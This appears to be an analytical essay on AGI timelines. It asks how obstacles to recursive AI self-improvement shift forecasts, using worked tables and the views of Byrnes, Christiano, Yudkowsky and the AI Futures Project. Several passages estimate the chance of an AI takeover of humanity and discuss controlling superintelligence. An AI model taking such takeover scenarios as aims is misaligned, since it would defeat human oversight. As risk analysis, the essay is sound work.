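| 0 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1 | 1.75 years | 0.75 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 4 | 4 years | none |

An obstacle that lasts a year delays AGI by only nine months, because ordinary research makes progress in the meantime. That progress leaves less work for RSI to speed up, which shortens the final interval by three months. However long the obstacle lasts, AGI arrives within four years, because ordinary research reaches it by then without strong RSI.

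An obstacle delays AGI more if RSI is faster. With k = 12, AGI would arrive in four months without an obstacle, and each year the obstacle lasted would add eleven months. The limit would still be four years, but AGI would arrive only two months after a two-year obstacle ended.

Whether an obstacle to RSI gives people more time before AGI depends on their original forecast. Someone who expected strong RSI to begin at once had a one-year window, which a two-year obstacle extends to two and a half years. Someone who expected AGI in four years without RSI gains no time, because their forecast already left RSI out.

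### Different kinds of obstacle

Obstacles don't all simply delay RSI. The next table keeps the same numbers and compares several kinds.

| Obstacle | Window | Final interval | Time added to a 1-year forecast | Time added to a 4-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays strong RSI by two years | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | none |
| The same, but companies remove it in one year | 1.75 years | 0.75 years | 0.75 years | none |
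| Halves the speed of RSI without delaying it | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | none |
| Blocks RSI permanently, but not AGI | 4 years | none | 3 years | none |
| Blocks both RSI and AGI for six years | 6 years | none | 5 years | 2 years |
| Limits AI only after AGI | 1 year | 1 year | none | none |

Companies are likely to move staff and money to work on such an obstacle, so an estimate of τ based on today's effort is probably too high, as in the second row.

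An obstacle lengthens the final interval before AGI only if it slows recursive self-improvement without stopping it. A shortage of chips to run AI researchers might do this, because a company could start automated research but not expand it quickly.

An obstacle can add time even to a forecast that doesn't rely on RSI, but only if AGI requires solving the same problem. Continual learning might be such a problem, if both AI researchers and AGI have to learn on the job. A delay of up to four years would change nothing in the first table, because AGI would still arrive after the obstacle disappears. Beyond four years, each extra year of delay adds a full year to the window. By then researchers have finished everything else, so AGI arrives as soon as they solve the problem or can build the solution into their systems, with no final interval.

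The last row covers obstacles, such as a lack of robots and factories, that might stop AGI from quickly becoming something far more powerful. Such a shortage would give people more time between AGI and that more powerful system, but it would not delay AGI itself. Mowshowitz points out that people use "timelines" for the time until many different events, including the first AI system with some ability, the automation of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. An obstacle can delay one of these events without delaying the others.

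These figures assume a constant baseline pace. If growth in compute slowed and the baseline pace halved after two years, ordinary research would take six years to reach AGI. A permanent obstacle to RSI would then add five years to a one-year forecast, rather than three. An obstacle is therefore more useful to people who want more time before AGI if it lasts until investment stops growing.

But companies may accumulate chips while they wait. If the extra chips let RSI multiply the pace by eight instead of four after a two-year delay, AGI would arrive after 2.25 years and the final interval would last three months.

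### Byrnes's new paradigm

Steven Byrnes expects an obstacle that blocks both RSI and AGI. He doesn't think language models will ever become AGI, however much companies enlarge or refine them. He expects AGI to come from a different paradigm, with a learning algorithm more like the brain's. He also doubts that language models will find this algorithm themselves, and regards them as helpful research tools, like software libraries and search engines.

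Byrnes guesses that once the new approach does anything clearly relevant to AGI, getting from there to superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially everything) would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario puts that figure at millions of person-years. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest he expects this stage to last. At the other extreme, a single training run might go from the first clearly relevant result to superintelligence within a week.

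Byrnes thinks this speed doesn't depend on RSI, because an AI system good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters most. Self-improvement would only slightly shorten the end of an already short stage, so an obstacle to RSI would add almost nothing to the time available after the new approach began to work.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the whole brain's design has to fit in the genome. Few changes separate the human brain from a chimpanzee's, yet that one design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has found it yet.

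One objection is that developers could add many of the advantages a machine has over a brain, such as size, speed and copying, before it reached human level. These would make up for its weaknesses, so progress through the human range would be gradual. Byrnes replies that something would still have to slow progress enough that early systems could do impressive things but not become superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of anything that would.

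That is weak support for a figure as low as 30 person-years. People often discover what slows a project down only when they try to finish it. The brain shows that a powerful algorithm is possible, but not how much engineering it would take to get one working on computer chips.

Readers of Byrnes's argument disagreed about whether it was good news. One wrote that if language models can't reach AGI, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, and called this "a big sigh of relief". Another replied that computing had only just become cheap enough to look for a better paradigm. This reader estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The same reader thought this alone should not raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

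Both readers were arguing about how long it would take to find the new paradigm, whereas Byrnes's most distinctive claim is about what happens after it is found. Someone could accept that claim and still expect the search to take twenty years. The time before AGI would then be long, but nearly all of the visible progress towards it would come in the last two years or less.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual takeoff

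Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, has long expected a more gradual transition. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI. The first might raise economic growth to 50% a year and the second to 100%, and he thought years would probably separate them.

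A slow takeoff in this sense can still be very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world in which AI can replace human workers and its output triples every year. In the year after AI output equals human output, it grows from 100% to 300% of the human level, so total output doubles. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1% as much as people did. Total output therefore also doubled over those four years, before the one-year doubling began, so the takeoff counts as slow.

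Christiano also wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, objected to this sentence in a published discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that the date of superintelligence depends on which view of takeoff is right. He said that on a correct graph, the slow takeoff curve would start rising a little before the fast one peaked, and would reach its own peak later.

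Suppose the last stage before superintelligence takes either one year (a fast takeoff) or three (a slow takeoff). If superintelligence arrives in year ten in both cases, the slow takeoff begins in year seven instead of year nine, so AI changes the world sooner. If the last stage begins in year seven in both cases, superintelligence arrives in year ten with a slow takeoff, instead of year eight with a fast one.

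The second comparison is the useful one for judging an obstacle. An obstacle that appears in the future can't make AI start affecting the world earlier. If it prolongs the last stage, AGI arrives later.

The two also disagreed about how long AI systems would be moderately good at improving themselves before they became very good at it. Yudkowsky accepted that the moderate stage would come first, but thought it might last a month or even an hour. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 further neutrons, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. He pointed out that an hour before the first reactor started its chain reaction, it was almost able to start one.

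The loop described in the previous section behaves similarly near its threshold, which is the point where each point of improvement leads to one more. If each point leads to 0.9 of another, the eventual speed-up is tenfold, and at 0.99 it is a hundredfold. A smooth improvement in AI can therefore abruptly change the pace of research, as Yudkowsky argued. But people would see years of very fast progress before the threshold if the loop took four years to strengthen from 0.9 to 1, and would get almost no warning if it took a week.

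If METR's assessment is right, AI had noticeably sped up Anthropic's work by the autumn of 2026 without setting off an intelligence explosion. So a period of moderate self-improvement exists and has lasted at least months, which counts against the shortest gaps Yudkowsky considered. This doesn't show that the period will last for years, because the self-improvement loop may be getting stronger quickly.

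### Forecasts that rely on automated research

The AI Futures Project, which employs several of the people behind *AI 2027*, has often revised its forecasts, and the revisions show how much the forecasts depend on RSI. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had implied. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

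In this case, the forecasters moved their dates back by years because they expected weaker recursive self-improvement. Their earlier dates had relied on AI systems giving more help in building their successors.

Forecasts soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled their speed, and that it would have to make them twenty times as fast to count as an Automated Coder. The gain over their unaided speed would therefore have to rise from 1 times that speed to 19 times, which is a little over four doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that would take about 21 months, until May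 2028.

This simple calculation keeps the doubling time constant, so it includes no further acceleration. In the group's full model, better AI speeds up research, but in August the forecasters added the time companies need to train new models before they can benefit from new algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, to allow for steps the model might have left out. These changes mainly lengthen the last part of the forecast, unlike an obstacle that delays the start of strong RSI.

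If progress is slower across the board, every stage takes proportionally longer. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same stage would begin in late 2027 and last about a year and a half, until mid-2029. By July, progress looked closer to 75% of the predicted pace.

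After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group revised its dates again. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models had given less than a 4% chance of this speedup by November. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the level at which a company would do better to rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

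They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

They compared several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher, only some of which include further acceleration from automated research.

| Method | Date | Includes further acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the recent pace of improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 | No |
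| Continuing the growth in research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | No |
| Continuing the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 | No |
| The group's full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Yes |

The full model's date is five to seven months earlier than the date from continuing the recent pace. Further acceleration accounts for only part of this difference, because the adjusted model usually also assumes that AI's research judgement is already better. On these figures, an obstacle that stopped RSI from getting stronger would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by months, and the forecast would still be 2027.

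The methods in the first three rows partly account for RSI, because the recent pace already includes the help AI now gives and they assume that this help continues. If AI stopped helping and progress slowed by a factor of 1.7, the nine months or so until the summer of 2027 would become about fifteen, and the date would move to early 2028. Even this later date assumes that other improvements, such as growth in computing power, continue as before.

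RSI makes a larger difference once AI can do all the coding. By one reader's reconstruction of the argument in *AI 2027*, researchers without AI help would need perhaps five years to get from there to AI that can do all the research. In the scenario, AI passes through this stage and reaches superintelligence within a single year. A permanent obstacle to RSI that appeared just after coding was fully automated would therefore add at least four years to that forecast.

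Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt these would change the main conclusions. METR's report was the largest single reason for the update, so if the true speed-up at Anthropic is near the low end of METR's range, much of the reason for revising the forecast disappears. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely but, unless there is a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028.

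### Christiano's new forecasts

Christiano also now considers very early dates possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. He put the chance of AI taking over from humans during that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

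In the three-lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He stressed that no quantitative model or comparable past event could give a precise probability. He thought a takeover would be about as likely as not if development were as fast and easy as possible.

Christiano's short forecast relies on recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would happen if AI research sped up the way mathematics had in October. By his estimate, AI systems produced more mathematical advances that month than the previous decade had. He acknowledged that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute. But it receives far more investment, because automating it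 is a major goal of the AI companies.

He also gave a second date that does not depend on a sudden acceleration. If progress continues as it has since 2018, he said, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. His one-year and four-year figures happen to match the worked example, in which AGI is one year away if RSI begins at once and four years away at the baseline pace. An obstacle to RSI would make his one-year scenario less likely, but not his four-year one. He sees no evidence that progress will slow within those four years, and thinks it is reasonably likely to continue for another ten years before any slowdown.

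The one-year scenario doesn't fit well with Christiano's 2018 prediction. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, and it would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, there would have been no earlier four-year doubling. The transition would be sudden by Christiano's definition, even though AI had improved gradually.

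### When removing RSI changes little

Other forecasters rely less on recursive self-improvement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo thinks an explosion before 2029 is more likely than not, so ruling it out would move his median past that year. Erdil gives it a 20% chance. If all the outcomes in that 20% led to full automation before 2040, ruling them out would move his median from the year by which he now sees a 50% chance of full automation to the year by which he now sees a 60% chance. He already expects most routes to full automation to take longer.

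In a forum comment, Vladimir Nesov described automated research as an explanation of how AGI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but having this explanation didn't make him think such an early arrival was more likely. Most of his probability came from unknown breakthroughs, or from larger systems turning out to have unexpected abilities, and he thought both depended on growth in compute. He gave a roughly 10% chance that AGI would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and about 10% for each of the next few years, with a median around 2032 or 2033.

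Nesov's position is reasonable if his 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 already allowed for a route he could not yet describe. But if later evidence ruled that route out, he should lower the probability somewhat. For example, if automated research accounted for half of the 10%, ruling it out would cut the chance to about 5%. His median would move only about three months later, because most of the probability falls after 2027.

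Arguments about recursive self-improvement (RSI) can matter for understanding how AGI might come about, yet barely affect when it is expected to arrive. A forecaster can test this by estimating when AGI would arrive if AI never helped with research more than it does now. If that date is close to their current forecast, an obstacle to RSI would add little time to their forecast.

### What a longer window is worth

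Even when an obstacle leaves more time before AGI, it may shorten the period in which people can prepare most effectively. Shortly before AGI, safety researchers could study systems close to it and use AI in their own work. Governments might also take the risks more seriously, but they would have less time for each decision.

We can put this trade-off into the worked example. Let an ordinary year provide one unit of useful preparation, and a year of the final interval b units. The total before AGI is then

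τ + b × (4 − τ)/4.

If b = 2, starting RSI immediately allows two units of preparation, and a two-year obstacle raises that to three. If b = 6, the same obstacle reduces the total from six units to five. The obstacle makes no difference at b = 4, where preparation and AI research speed up by the same factor during the final interval. A delay helps if RSI speeds up AI research more than it speeds up preparation, and hurts if it does the opposite.

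Much of the necessary preparation seems hard to speed up. AI can help draft a treaty or find weaknesses in a company's security, but governments still have to agree on the treaty and people still have to install the equipment. Christiano argues that companies should pause improvements to their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be very risky, because somebody could steal the systems or the methods for building them. b is low for this kind of preparation, so a longer window is useful even if it ends abruptly.

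Christiano also hopes that during the explosion, AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence, since he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to work. They would need a long final interval to do this. Byrnes doubts that they could succeed. He expects that by the time the new kind of AI could contribute to safety research, it could more easily invent superintelligence, so he wants the safety work done before the new paradigm looks relevant.

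The same tradeoff applies to policies that restrain RSI. In the worked example, a two-year ban on automated AI research would delay AGI until two and a half years from now, with strong RSI in the last six months. If a rule instead let RSI begin immediately but limited it to twice the baseline pace, AGI would arrive in two years, with strong RSI throughout. AGI would arrive six months sooner than under the ban, but people would have four times as long to watch AI improve itself and respond.

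People could also study advanced AI outside the final interval. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could automate all of them. Suppose AI in the example reaches 20% when half of the four years' work is done. AGI follows six months later if there is no obstacle or if the obstacle lasts two years. It follows fifteen months later if the obstacle lasts three years, and two years later if the obstacle is permanent. A long obstacle can therefore shorten the final interval while giving people more time with AI that is already powerful.

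People might not use the extra time well. Yudkowsky doubts that governments respond to warnings as safety researchers imagine. He pointed out in 2021 that rich countries did not rush to build more COVID vaccine factories once most of them had their own supplies. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is inadequate if it needs more time than we would have if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

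How much an obstacle helps therefore depends on when people start to prepare. A law that takes two years to pass fits into a window of two and a half years only if legislators start within the first six months. If they wait until strong RSI has visibly begun, a two-year obstacle leaves them six months before AGI, when they would have had a year without it.
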